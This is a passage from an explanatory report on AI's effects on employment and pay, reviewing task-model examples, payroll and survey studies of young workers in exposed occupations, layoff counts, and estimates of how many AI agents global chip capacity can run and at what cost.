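| Both | about 0 | +245% | 1.78 |

Cheaper AI helps both groups of workers a little, and helps graduates more. In the second row, wider use of AI surprisingly makes the economy poorer and cuts graduates' consumption by 5%, because firms in the model have to depend more on an input they have little of. A firm in the task model would not make that change, since it gives a task to a machine only when the machine is cheaper. One interpretation Luduvice and Pinheiro suggest, that chief executives are pushing for broader adoption of AI, fits the result well. An order to use AI everywhere could reduce output if it covers tasks that people still do better.

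AI's share of output is about 14% in Yango's model but 1.3% in Luduvice and Pinheiro's. In a competitive economy, 10% more of an input raises output by roughly a tenth of that input's share. With a 1.3% share, 10% more AI capital would therefore raise output by about 0.13%, not 1.38%, and the effects on wages would probably be smaller too. But Luduvice and Pinheiro estimate that the stock of AI capital, adjusted for chip quality, grew much faster than 10%, at about 85% a year between 2018 and 2024.

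### The last human task

The ten-task example gives a striking result when AI keeps taking over tasks at a cost of 1 each:

| Tasks AI does | Cost per unit | Employment change at *e* = 0.5 | Employment change at *e* = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 64 | −25% | +46% |
| 8 | 28 | −62% | +155% |
| 9 | 19 | −77% | +177% |
| 10 | 10 | −100% | −100% |

If demand is elastic enough, employment grows until AI does the tenth and last task, then drops to zero. The example probably exaggerates the growth, because customers would have to buy about 28 times as many units when AI does nine tasks, and most markets would run out of buyers before that. But it shows why years of rising employment in an occupation would not prove that it is safe from AI.

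Pay can also rise and then fall. Suppose AI does nine tasks for 9 in total, few people can do the tenth task well, and this shortage keeps the product's price at 40. That leaves up to 31 for a task that used to earn 10. At *e* = 2, pay for that task could triple while the total human work needed for the product fell to about 63% of its original amount. Once AI can do the tenth task for 1, no employer has a reason to pay a person more than that for it. The worker then has to find other work, and its pay depends on how much of the other work in the economy AI can do by then.

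If almost anyone can do the last task, competition between workers keeps its pay near 10 and the price falls to 19. Autor (2024) likewise argues in *Automation, New Work, & Human Expertise* that automating the routine parts of experts' work makes the remaining parts more valuable, provided that the supply of experts can't expand easily. The effect therefore depends on which tasks are automated. Autor uses London's black-cab drivers as an example of stranded expertise. They spent years memorising the city's streets, and navigation apps now give any driver directions. A person still drives the cab, but more people can drive than can find their way around London from memory.

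Automation can also improve the human work that remains. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) studies jobs in which a weak result on one task reduces the value of all the others, and the worker divides a fixed amount of time between tasks. EIG's *The Last Ten Per Cent* gives the example of a radiologist who no longer has to do routine triage and can spend more time on difficult diagnoses. As an invented example, suppose a job has two tasks, the worker does each at 80% of perfect quality, and the value of the result is the product of the two, or 64%. If a machine does one task at 90% and the worker uses the spare time to raise the other to 95%, the value rises to about 86%. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that exposure scores, which add up tasks one at a time, overstate how many workers AI will displace from jobs like this.

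How long people keep the last task in a job depends partly on how many tasks the job contains. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) assumes that a job disappears only when AI can do all of its core tasks. If AI can do a share *β* of all tasks, and a job's *τ* core tasks are drawn at random from them, the chance that AI can do the whole job is *β*^*τ*. When AI can do 90% of tasks, it can do 81% of jobs with two core tasks but only 35% of jobs with ten. When it can do 99% of tasks, it can do 90% of jobs with ten core tasks.

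The tasks in a real job aren't selected at random. A translator's tasks, for example, resemble each other, so a model that can do one can probably do most of the rest, and AI could take over the whole job sooner than the formula suggests. Imas adds in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* that bringing AI into an organisation is expensive, so a firm is more likely to pay for it when it can automate a whole job and not just one task. Jobs with few tasks are therefore at greater risk, even when their exposure scores are no higher than those of more varied jobs.

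## What do employment data show so far?

In the United States, employers have been hiring fewer people in their early twenties for the occupations most exposed to AI. Employment of older workers in the same occupations has held up, and total employment is still growing. Researchers mainly disagree about how large the fall in hiring is nationwide and how much of it AI has caused.

### Young workers in exposed occupations

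In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) use payroll records from ADP, which processes pay for other US firms. Their main sample has 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month, at firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. They sort occupations into fifths by exposure score and track employment from November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

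Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three fifths. Employment in the exposed occupations is therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.81). The same calculation gave a shortfall of 15% in July 2025. Workers aged 35 to 49 show no such gap, and their employment in the exposed occupations grew by about 10%.

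The gap comes from slower hiring, not layoffs. After 2022, the rate at which young workers left their jobs fell at least as much in highly exposed occupations as in others. Slower hiring can shrink a workforce quickly. Suppose a firm has 100 junior analysts, a quarter of them leave each year, and it normally replaces them all. If it hires only 15 a year instead, it will have about 83 analysts after two years without laying anyone off.

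The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's indicators show the strongest link between automation and employment among the youngest workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds grew by about 10 percentage points less where the share of automation in Claude use was one standard deviation higher. Workers aged 41 to 49 did slightly better where augmentation was more common. This is roughly what the task model predicts if AI can do many beginners' tasks but makes experienced people's remaining tasks more valuable.

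US government records show a similar pattern. *You're (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026) compares combinations of industry and state, such as insurance in Ohio, by their exposure to AI. In the most exposed fifth, employment of 22- to 24-year-olds fell by 12% over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, mainly because employers hired fewer of them. These records don't depend on which firms use ADP, but they sort workers by industry, not occupation, so they can't show whether an insurer stopped hiring programmers or receptionists.

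Some young people who miss out on these jobs find worse-paid ones. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, looks at new graduates by college major. Initial employment fell by 5 percentage points among those with the most exposed majors, and their earnings fell by 13%, partly because more of them went into lower-paying sectors. Employment figures alone understate the harm, because a graduate who hoped to write software and now works in a shop counts as employed.

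### Is AI the cause?

ChatGPT's effects on employment are hard to measure because several other changes around the time of its release could have hurt young office workers in particular. US interest rates had started rising in March 2022, technology companies were cutting back after hiring heavily during the pandemic, and many office jobs had gone remote. The pandemic had also disrupted the education of the people then entering the job market.

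Brynjolfsson and colleagues try to separate these causes by comparing the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth, at firms that have been in the data since 2018. The 95% confidence intervals below are calculated from their standard errors.

| What the comparison adjusts for | Employment gap, ages 22–25 (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | −18 | −25 to −11 |
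| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 | −26 to −10 |
| Remote work | −15 | −24 to −6 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9 | −19 to +1 |
| All three | −8 | −19 to +3 |

Interest rates explain almost none of the gap, although the measure of sensitivity to rates comes from before 2020 and may suit construction better than office work. Leaving out computer occupations also changes the gap little, so it is not due only to a slump in hiring programmers.

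Adjusting for education halves the gap, but it is hard to say whether this adjustment is right. It removes an effect unrelated to AI if the pandemic left graduates less well prepared, but it removes part of AI's effect if AI is good at what people learn in college. In occupations where few workers have degrees, young people's employment also fell in the most exposed jobs and grew in the least exposed, which is some evidence that AI contributed to the gap.

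The adjustments also make the estimates less precise. A gap of about 7 points could be distinguished from chance without any adjustments, but with all three it would have to be about 11 points, so the study could easily miss a real effect of 8.

Researchers still disagree about the role of remote work. Lambert and Schindler, who use online professional profiles and job adverts, find that controlling for remote work greatly weakens the link between AI exposure and junior hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could with ADP's data, and the link remained, so the disagreement seems to come more from the data than from the method.

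Part of the decline is a return to normal after the pandemic. Between 2018–19 and mid-2020, employment of young workers in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed, then fell by about 30. The first 13 points of the fall had reversed the earlier rise by about November 2022. The other 17 came later, so the end of pandemic hiring cannot easily explain them.

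The timing is also a problem for the AI explanation. Tucker says hiring fell immediately after ChatGPT's release, and according to a policy brief from SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, other studies in the United States and Britain find effects beginning in 2022. Few employers could have reorganised their work around a chatbot within weeks of its release. Some may have stopped hiring in anticipation, but the earliest part of the decline probably has other causes. The widening from 15% to 19% between July 2025 and June 2026 is better evidence of an AI effect, because by then interest rates had stopped rising and AI had become much more capable.

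The choice of exposure score matters less. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried five alternatives, and with each one young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth fell by 10% to 13%. But this agreement doesn't prove that AI is responsible. The scores all tend to rank office jobs highly, so anything else that hurts young office workers would show up under every score.

The 19% figure is probably too high for the country as a whole, because ADP's sample has few very small firms and contains more exposed occupations than the US economy does. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared ADP's data with the American Community Survey, a large government survey, for 2022 to 2024. Employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 13.2 points relative to the least exposed fifth in ADP's data, but by 2.2 points in the survey. The survey estimate's confidence interval ran from a 5.5-point fall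 to a 1.1-point rise.

The two sources' results are similar for professional, information and financial services, where the gap is 23 points in ADP's data and 21 in the survey. In education, health and public administration, young people's employment grew about 25 points faster in the most exposed jobs than in the least exposed according to the survey, but 7 points slower according to ADP's data. Young people may have moved to employers that ADP's sample covers poorly. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights the survey also explain part of the difference, and without the weights the survey's gap is 4.7 points.

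### Studies that find little or no effect

*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) links detailed Danish records of pay and hours to surveys of 25,000 workers in 11 occupations highly exposed to AI, including marketing, teaching and IT support. It compares changes in pay and hours for workers and workplaces that had adopted chatbots with changes for those that had not. Most employers in these occupations had launched chatbot initiatives, and workers reported benefits, but the effect on earnings and recorded hours was close to zero. The estimates rule out an average effect larger than 2% after two years. Denmark is a clear example of the wider pattern described in *AI and the Job Market* (Lorica, 2026), in which AI is changing work faster than it changes employment.

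*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, another version of the Danish study, finds the same result for early-career jobs, intensive users and workplaces that invested heavily in AI, so the average is unlikely to be hiding an effect on young workers. The Danish records stop in December 2024, before AI systems could do long tasks with little supervision, but ADP's data already showed a large gap by then.

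A better explanation may be that the studies compare different things. Suppose one marketing agency adopts AI, wins clients from an agency that has not, and keeps all its staff while the other stops hiring. Comparing the two would suggest that AI is good for employment, even though the industry now employs fewer people. The Danish method, which compares adopters with non-adopters, would also miss a slowdown that affected both equally. ADP's comparison between occupations would pick up both effects, but also anything else that happened to exposed occupations. It is also possible that AI has affected hiring in the United States but not in Denmark.

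The Yale Budget Lab, a policy research centre, measures how the mix of occupations across the US labour market has changed since ChatGPT's release, according to Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*. If AI were automating jobs on a large scale, the share of people working in the jobs most at risk would shrink. After 33 months, the researchers found a broadly stable labour market. The lab's analysis of October 14, 2026 again found no clear link between AI use and employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

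This doesn't contradict the payroll study, because the effect on young workers is too small to change the national figures much. The two most exposed fifths of occupations held about 57% of the jobs of 22- to 25-year-olds in November 2022. If employment in those occupations had grown by 10% instead of falling by 11%, this age group would have about 12% more jobs. But it makes up less than a tenth of ADP's sample, so the missing jobs come to less than 1.2% of the total. In a study of all workers, a change that small could easily be missed among the ordinary shifts between occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues themselves find no widespread job losses. Across all ages, employment in the most exposed fifth grew by about 4%, compared with 6% overall.

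Unemployment among new graduates hasn't jumped either. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) used June to August 2026 data from the Current Population Survey, the government's monthly survey of households, to compare recent graduates with older graduates and with young people who had no degree. Recent graduates' unemployment did not rise significantly relative to either group, even when the count included people who wanted a job but did not meet the official definition of unemployment.

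A survey like this can only detect fairly large changes. Suppose it reaches 2,000 recent graduates each summer and 6% of them are unemployed. The rate would have to rise by about 1.5 percentage points between summers to stand out from chance. If unemployment among the most exposed fifth of graduates rose by 5 points, the overall rate would rise by only 1 point. The earnings losses in *Graduating into Disruption* would not appear in the unemployment rate, because those graduates have jobs.

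### Missing office jobs and announced layoffs

Another way to look for an effect is to compare employment with its past trend. The Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, and RAISE US, co-founded by former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, did this in *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*. Its main result, reported in *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026), is that the United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, whereas the 2005–19 trend would have led to 33.4 million. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

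The shortfall of 1.5 million depends heavily on the assumed growth trend. If white-collar employment would have grown by a quarter of a percentage point less each year after 2019, the shortfall would be about 0.9 million. There is also no comparison group to show what would have happened without AI. The researchers say that higher interest rates and the end of pandemic hiring may explain some of the shortfall. The figure is therefore good evidence that office employment is weak, but it provides little evidence of the cause.

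Their data on job adverts are more specific to AI. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of adverts was 3% to 8% below its 2021–26 average in the year to June 2026, while it barely changed across the whole economy. This is a small shift. If 20% of adverts are normally for entry-level jobs, the share would now be between 18.4% and 19.4%. The average also includes the pandemic hiring boom, so some decline from it would be unsurprising.

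Economists at the investment bank Goldman Sachs have become more confident that AI is affecting jobs. In August 2026 they found that entry-level workers were more vulnerable (PYMNTS, *Goldman Finds Entry-Level Workers More Vulnerable to AI Displacement*, 2026), but that the effects were limited to a few industries. By late October they saw effects outside technology, in finance, telecoms and administrative services. *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026) describes both findings. It also reports that, by the bank's latest count, companies attributed about 1,200 layoffs to AI in October and 208,000 since May 2023.

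The total works out at about 5,000 a month, so October was a quiet month. Sarah Dong, the Goldman strategist who wrote the latest note, thinks AI's effects have become more visible recently. That doesn't fit well with a quiet October unless most of those effects are in hiring, and an estimate from her colleague Joseph Briggs suggests that they are. According to The News International's *AI will cost 15m US jobs* (2026), Briggs said in July that industries such as technology, consulting and graphic design were losing 10,000 to 15,000 jobs a month, far more than companies attribute to AI.

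Companies' stated reasons are not very reliable. A company with falling sales may prefer to tell investors that AI has made it more efficient, while one that has automated jobs may keep quiet to avoid bad publicity. The count also leaves out workers whom a company never replaced. *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) uses unemployment insurance claims instead of company announcements. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe related work by Hyman's team as suggestive evidence that layoffs have risen among exposed college-educated workers in California.

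The data-centre boom is also creating jobs. In *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, Lichtenberg (2026) compares the 208,000 cuts with 319,000 new construction jobs building data centres. The difference between these figures is not AI's net effect on employment, because the count of cuts excludes slower hiring and many of the construction jobs will end when the buildings are finished. People laid off from jobs such as copywriting are also unlikely to move straight into trades such as electrical work.

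Larger layoffs may still come. Lichtenberg's *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (2026) reports Briggs's finding that companies have historically waited for economic downturns to make automation layoffs. If they do so again, the small number of layoffs in a growing economy is only weak evidence that AI can't replace many workers. Briggs forecasts that AI will displace about 15 million US workers over a decade, an average of 125,000 a month. Briggs estimates that current losses are about a tenth of that, so the forecast depends on a large acceleration that has not yet appeared in the data.

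People often confuse forecasts like this with measurements in public debate. The advocacy group TechEquity reviewed 28 widely cited studies for *AI & Jobs* and grouped together 13 that found AI "is causing or will cause" significant job displacement.

### Has AI lowered pay?

Base pay in exposed occupations has changed much less than employment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find little difference in pay trends by age or exposure. Average pay can rise simply because a firm hires fewer low-paid beginners, so they also looked at people who stayed at the same firm. These workers' pay grew more slowly in exposed occupations, but the difference was small compared with the gap in employment. ADP's pay data leave out bonuses, overtime, commissions and company shares, which can be a large part of pay in the most exposed occupations.

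Edlich and Slok (2026) reach nearly the opposite conclusion in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, written for the asset manager Apollo. They compare 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025 and estimate a 6.7% decline in real wage growth in those where people use Claude most, but find no detectable effect on employment. They put the total loss at $28 billion a year for 5.8 million workers, or about $4,800 each. That is 6.7% of a $72,000 salary, so they seem to mean that pay is 6.7% lower than it would have been, which is a large effect.

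Edlich and Slok's employment result is compatible with the payroll study. If people aged 22 to 25 held a tenth of the jobs in an occupation and their number fell by 19%, total employment would fall by only about 2%, which could easily go unnoticed in data on whole occupations. Their wage result is more doubtful. They estimate a 24.3% decline for service workers and no significant effect for top earners, although AI is best at the office work that many top earners do. A drop that large would probably be obvious in payroll records, so something other than AI may be affecting the low-paid occupations in their sample.

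The 13% fall in exposed graduates' earnings is easier to reconcile with steady base pay. An employer can hire fewer new programmers without cutting their pay, and the graduates it turns away may earn less elsewhere. That loss would appear in studies that follow people but not in those that follow jobs.

### Unemployment and productivity

The wider US labour market looks fairly healthy. In *High Frequency Labor Market Indicators (9/24)*, Berger (2026) saw growing evidence in September that it was regaining momentum after a pause of a few months. Goldman expects the "low-hire, low-fire" market to last another year, according to Lichtenberg's *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (2026). In such a market, unemployment can stay low while people without a job struggle to find one, and new graduates suffer most because they all need to be hired. Dong also notes that unemployment among early-career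 technology workers has risen above the industry average. On its own this means little, since young workers usually have higher unemployment than older ones.

If AI were replacing workers on a large scale, output per hour should be growing unusually fast. Wilkins writes that there is still little evidence that generative AI raises productivity at work, and cites a report by the workplace analytics company ActivTrak. The report found that people who use AI at work spend 90 minutes more per day working than people who don't. That comparison can't show that AI creates extra work, because busy people may be more likely to use AI.

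National productivity figures cannot rule out the effects that the payroll study describes. If the whole ADP gap were due to AI and held across the country, and firms produced just as much without the missing young workers, output per worker would be about 1.2% higher after more than three and a half years. That is about a third of a percentage point a year, which normal swings in productivity growth would easily hide.

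## How many AI workers can the world's chips run, and at what cost?

The effect of AI on jobs depends partly on how many AI workers there are, and the supply of chips limits that number. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI could run about 7 million AI workers, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. A year later, it estimated that the AI chips shipped from 2025 to 2027 could supply as many working hours as about 140 million to 720 million full-time employees. The difference between the two estimates does not measure growth, because the first covers only OpenAI, the second covers the whole industry, and they define a worker differently.

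### OpenAI's AI workers in 2025

Language models read and write text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Epoch AI estimated how many tokens OpenAI's GPT-5 generated each day, then divided that number by the tokens that would match one person's working day.

Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's daily tokens from both hardware and use. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 480,000 H100s for inference (researchers use the H100, an Nvidia chip, as a unit of compute). Since chips rarely run at full speed, these could do about 10^25 calculations a day. GPT-5 probably needed 100 to 600 billion calculations per token, which gives roughly 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. The estimate from use started with the roughly 4 billion messages that ChatGPT probably sent each day. If each message took 4,000 tokens, and customers who build GPT-5 into their own software added another 25%, the total was 20 trillion.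 Epoch AI combined the two estimates and got a median of about 19 trillion.

The harder step is deciding how much AI matches a person's day:

| Method | What matches one person | AI workers OpenAI could run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Thinking speed | 240,000 tokens a day | About 80 million |
| Software tasks | 0.8–8 million tokens a day | 2.4–24 million |
| Calculations in the brain | 10^15 calculations a second | About 100,000 |

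The thinking-speed method assumes that people think at about 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in eight hours. It treats a token from GPT-5 as equal to a token of human thought, which may greatly overstate the value of GPT-5's tokens. The software method instead uses METR's tasks. GPT-5 typically needed 100,000 to 1 million tokens for a task that takes a person an hour, so an eight-hour day's work would take 800,000 to 8 million.

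Epoch AI gets its median of 7 million by combining these two methods. That figure is close to the middle of the software range, so it is mainly an estimate for software work. In translation, GPT-5 needs far fewer tokens than a person's thinking time would suggest, so the same chips could do the work of more translators than programmers.

Some earlier estimates divided the available compute by the computing power of a human brain, assumed to be 10^15 calculations a second. This gives a much lower figure of about 100,000 AI workers, mainly because GPT-5 would use only about 1 to 5 trillion calculations a second to produce 380 words a minute, at least 200 times fewer than the brain is assumed to use. The brain-based count also has each brain working 24 hours a day. On the eight-hour day that the other methods use, it would be about 350,000. Nobody knows how many calculations a brain does, so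 I would give this method much less weight than the one based on finished tasks.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts the world total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents around the start of 2026. OpenAI had only about 1.1 million in late 2025, including chips for training. If every owner had used its chips as OpenAI did, the world could have run about 95 million AI workers, with the same enormous uncertainty.

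### From memory chips to AI agents

Epoch AI's October 2026 estimate counts agents instead of tokens. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, define an agent as one continuously running session of a model like those behind Claude Code. The calculation has four steps:

1. Take the projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory inside AI chips, for 2025 to 2027. The supply of this memory limits how many AI chips manufacturers can make.
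2. Work out how many chips equivalent to Nvidia's GB300 that memory could supply. Each GB300 has about 288 gigabytes.
3. Multiply by the number of agents that each chip can run at the same time.
4. Convert agents into full-time employees. A week has 168 hours and a full-time job takes about 40, so an agent that never stops supplies the hours of 168/40 = 4.2 employees.

| Model | Agents running at once | Full-time equivalents |
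| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5 | 30–60 million | About 130–250 million |
| Range for leading models | About 30–170 million | About 140–720 million |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper model | 1.9 billion | 8 billion |

The agent counts for Fable 5 and the leading models come from Stewart's *The Epoch Brief* of October 8, 2026. For comparison, Li and Bye estimate that the United States has about 100 million knowledge workers.

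The choice of model makes a big difference at the third step, and so does the amount of text each agent has to keep in view. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) works through the reasons using Kimi K2.6, an open model, on racks of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips. To write each token, the chips have to read the whole model from memory, which is 500 gigabytes. They can do this once for many users at the same time. But each user also has a separate cache, a stored record of the text so far, and the chips have to read that too. With about 8,000 tokens of text per user and *B* users, the time to read everything is:

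seconds per token ≈ (500 + 0.28*B*) / 576,000

Here 576,000 is the number of gigabytes the rack can read per second. Going from one user to 870 raises the time from 0.87 to about 1.3 milliseconds, so the rack writes 870 times as many tokens in one and a half times as long. This is why AI companies serve users in large batches. At about 870 users, the chips are calculating as fast as they can, so adding more users doesn't raise total output. With 25,000 tokens of text per user, they reach that limit at only 130 users.

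Epoch AI adjusted this theory to fit 111 test runs, then applied it to the 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 chips that Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025. The last column below shows the results divided by 35 tokens a second, the slowest speed that Epoch AI assumes users would accept.

| Text each agent keeps in view | Tokens written per second, all chips | Agents per chip |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion | About 170 |
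| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion | About 50 |
| 128,000 tokens | 500 million | About 4 |

The same chips can therefore run about 40 times as many agents on short jobs as on long ones. An agent answering a simple customer query might need only a few thousand tokens, while one changing a large program may need to keep much of the code in its context. Counts of agents are more reliable when they are based on realistic work. Artificial Analysis' *All articles* describes a test that replays real coding sessions on a computer system to measure how many agents the system can run before they become too slow.

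The totals for 2027 also assume that all the new chips run agents, but AI companies need many of them for training and experiments. If only 20% served paying customers, a share Li and Bye use in their revenue calculation, the chips would supply as many working hours as about 28 million to 144 million full-time employees. Data centres may also install the chips more slowly than manufacturers ship them.

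Step four probably also overstates the number of workers, because an agent that has to wait for a person's answer can't work through the night. If it works only during that person's office hours, it supplies the hours of one employee, not 4.2. The operator can use the chips for other customers outside those hours, but only if enough customers are in other time zones or have work that can run overnight.

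### How fast is capacity growing?

The world's stock of AI compute has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Epoch AI's chip sales data. But Epoch AI estimates that growth in the compute added each quarter has slowed, from about sixfold in 2023 to about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, or a doubling every nine months. If this continues, growth of the total stock will also fall towards 2.5-fold a year. There are signs of a further slowdown, but they could be due to chance or to a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin.

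Supply from other companies is still rising quickly. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Broadcom shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026, twice as much as in the second. The third-quarter shipments equal roughly an eighth of the world's AI compute at the start of the year.

The capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in one year, while the number of simple calculations that chips can do grew 2.6-fold (Li, *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*). The figures differ because Epoch AI now measures capacity with an index that includes memory and communication between chips as well as calculations per second (Li, 2026, *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*). For an agent with a lot of text in view, faster memory can help more than faster calculation.

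This advantage may not last. Epoch AI estimated in May that memory speed was growing 4.1-fold a year and calculation speed 3.4-fold, and expected the slower-growing of the two to become the limit eventually. Companies may also use the extra capacity to run larger models instead of more agents. The same chips can run about 30 to 60 times as many agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro as on Fable 5. Even if capacity grew 4.6-fold a year, it would take between two and three years to grow that much, so the choice of model can affect the number of agents more than a couple of years of building data centres.

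### What does an hour of AI work cost?

Li and Bye calculate that if 20% of the compute served paying customers at current prices, it would earn $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion a year. The top of this range is about twice the bottom, as with the estimate of 6 to 12 million Fable 5 agents. If the two ranges correspond, each agent would earn about $50 an hour, working all 8,760 hours of the year. If the revenue instead corresponds to the wider range for leading models, the price could be anywhere from about $9 to $100 an hour.

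Some models, including older ones, cost much less to run. According to Epoch AI's May figures, $300 bought about 5 million output tokens from Claude Opus 4.7 or 25 million from Kimi K2.6. At 35 tokens a second, an hour of continuous work would cost about $7.60 with Opus 4.7 and $1.50 with Kimi.

A software engineer earns $50 to $100 an hour, so a $50 agent that gets the same amount done in an hour costs between half as much and the same. How much an employer really saves depends on how fast the agent works and how much of its work is good enough to use. Suppose an agent costs *p* an hour and attempts *v* hours' worth of human work in that time. A person spends *k* on checking each hour's worth, and a share *s* passes. Then:

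cost of one hour's worth of usable work = (*p*/*v* + *k*) / *s*

If *p* is $50, the agent works five times as fast as a person, half of its work passes, and each check takes an $80-an-hour engineer ten minutes, the cost is about $47. If the agent's price then falls 13-fold, the cost falls only to about $28, nearly all of it for the engineer's time, so this employer would gain more from AI that made fewer mistakes than from cheaper AI.

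Some employers already spend heavily on tokens. Epoch AI cites reports that Apple allows some of its software engineers up to $300 of tokens a day. Using the full allowance would add about 40% to 75% to the cost of employing an engineer who earns $400 to $800 a day. The $300 is a limit, not an average, but it suggests that Apple expects AI to make some engineers much more productive.

The price of AI work of a given standard is falling quickly. In *The plunging price of thought*, Roodman (2026) tracks the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of maths, science and games of skill. Since 2023 this cost has fallen by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) calculate that this is four times as fast as the fall in the cost of DNA sequencing and 18 times as fast as the fall in the cost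 of lithium batteries.

*The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026) repeats one of the study's examples. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model scored 75% on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, at about $0.30 per question. By mid-2026, GPT-5.6 Luna could get roughly the same score for $0.0004 per question. Costs fall fastest for abilities that only the best models have. According to 爱范儿's *AI智力进入大降价时代* (2026), a Chinese article about the study, the cost of a new record score falls by about 66% a quarter at first, or 75-fold a year, and the decline slows after about two years.

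Other estimates vary a lot. An earlier study by Epoch AI found that the price per token fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the test and the score, but this measure leaves out the extra cost when a model writes more tokens to reach an answer. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) uses the cost of running whole tests and finds a fall of about 5-fold to 10-fold a year. It also cites research in which the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one maths test and only 3.2-fold on another. A fall of about 5-fold to 15-fold a year seems a reasonable summary for tests like these, though it may be slower for long tasks at work. Some companies may train cheap models to do well on well-known tests, and a small model that matches an older one on science questions could still be worse at managing a week-long project.

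Customers don't necessarily pay less, either. TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026) notes that the study does not measure the average price of AI. A law firm that could get last year's quality for a thirteenth of the price may prefer to pay the old price for a better model.

### Tokens, hours and finished work

Counts of AI workers are only as reliable as the conversion from tokens or hours to work. An agent that writes 35 tokens a second produces about 21 million in a week. That equals nearly 18 full-time people by Epoch AI's thinking-speed method, between 0.5 and 5 by the software method, and 4.2 by working hours. The software and hours methods agree fairly well, which is mildly reassuring. However, the software method is based on GPT-5's token use, and newer models may need more or fewer tokens.

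Meta's token use is further evidence against the thinking-speed method. Epoch AI reports that the company's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month, including an estimated 1 million or so output tokens per employee per day. At the thinking-speed method's 240,000 tokens per worker a day, Meta would have gained about 350,000 AI workers, four times its human staff. If its workforce had in effect grown fivefold, Meta would presumably have produced far more than it did. The software method gives about 10,000 to 100,000 AI workers, which is more plausible but could still be too high if employees discarded much of the work.

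Many reported token counts also include text that the models only read. *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* (Downing, 2026) reports that agents used 7.3 trillion tokens and people used 1.4 trillion on OpenRouter, a service that offers access to many companies' models. But the agents were mostly rereading text. An agent fixing a bug may reread the same files dozens of times before it changes a line. Google's figure of 1.2 billion tokens a second probably includes reading too. If its models read eight tokens for each one they write, they write only about 130 million a second.

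AI's speed advantage depends on the task. *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) estimates that the world's chips could run 6.8 million "digital employees", which could write as much code and as many documents as 68 million to 680 million people. When they have to click through menus in ordinary desktop software, they are no faster than people and sometimes slower, so they might replace the output of fewer than 7 million people in that kind of work. In one study of computer use, agents needed 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps as people to finish the same tasks.

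Forecasts that give the number of copies and their speed separately are easier to interpret. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that by the end of 2027, a leading company will be able to use 6% of its compute to run about 1 million copies of a superintelligent AI at 50 times human thinking speed. Multiplied together, these figures are equivalent to 50 million people thinking at normal speed. But the million fast researchers would still have to wait for experiments to finish, so they might achieve much less than 50 million normal-speed researchers who had time to run their own experiments.

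Newer models can also use up some of the extra capacity. *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* describes how reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, do better on many tasks when given a larger budget. Gundlach and colleagues find that much of the progress on difficult tests has depended on more expensive models. If a day's work takes 10 million tokens instead of 2.5 million, the same chips can run only a quarter as many AI workers, although each may do work that the older ones couldn't.

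Finally, demand may not keep up with capacity. If the leading AI companies' revenue keeps growing fivefold a year, Li and Bye expect it to reach about $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027. That is well under half of the $2.6 trillion that a fifth of the new compute could earn at current prices, even by the lower estimate. To sell that much work, the companies would need demand to grow even faster than it has so far. Otherwise they would have to cut prices, use more of the chips for research, or leave some of them idle.

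## Do AI earnings pay for the next data centres?

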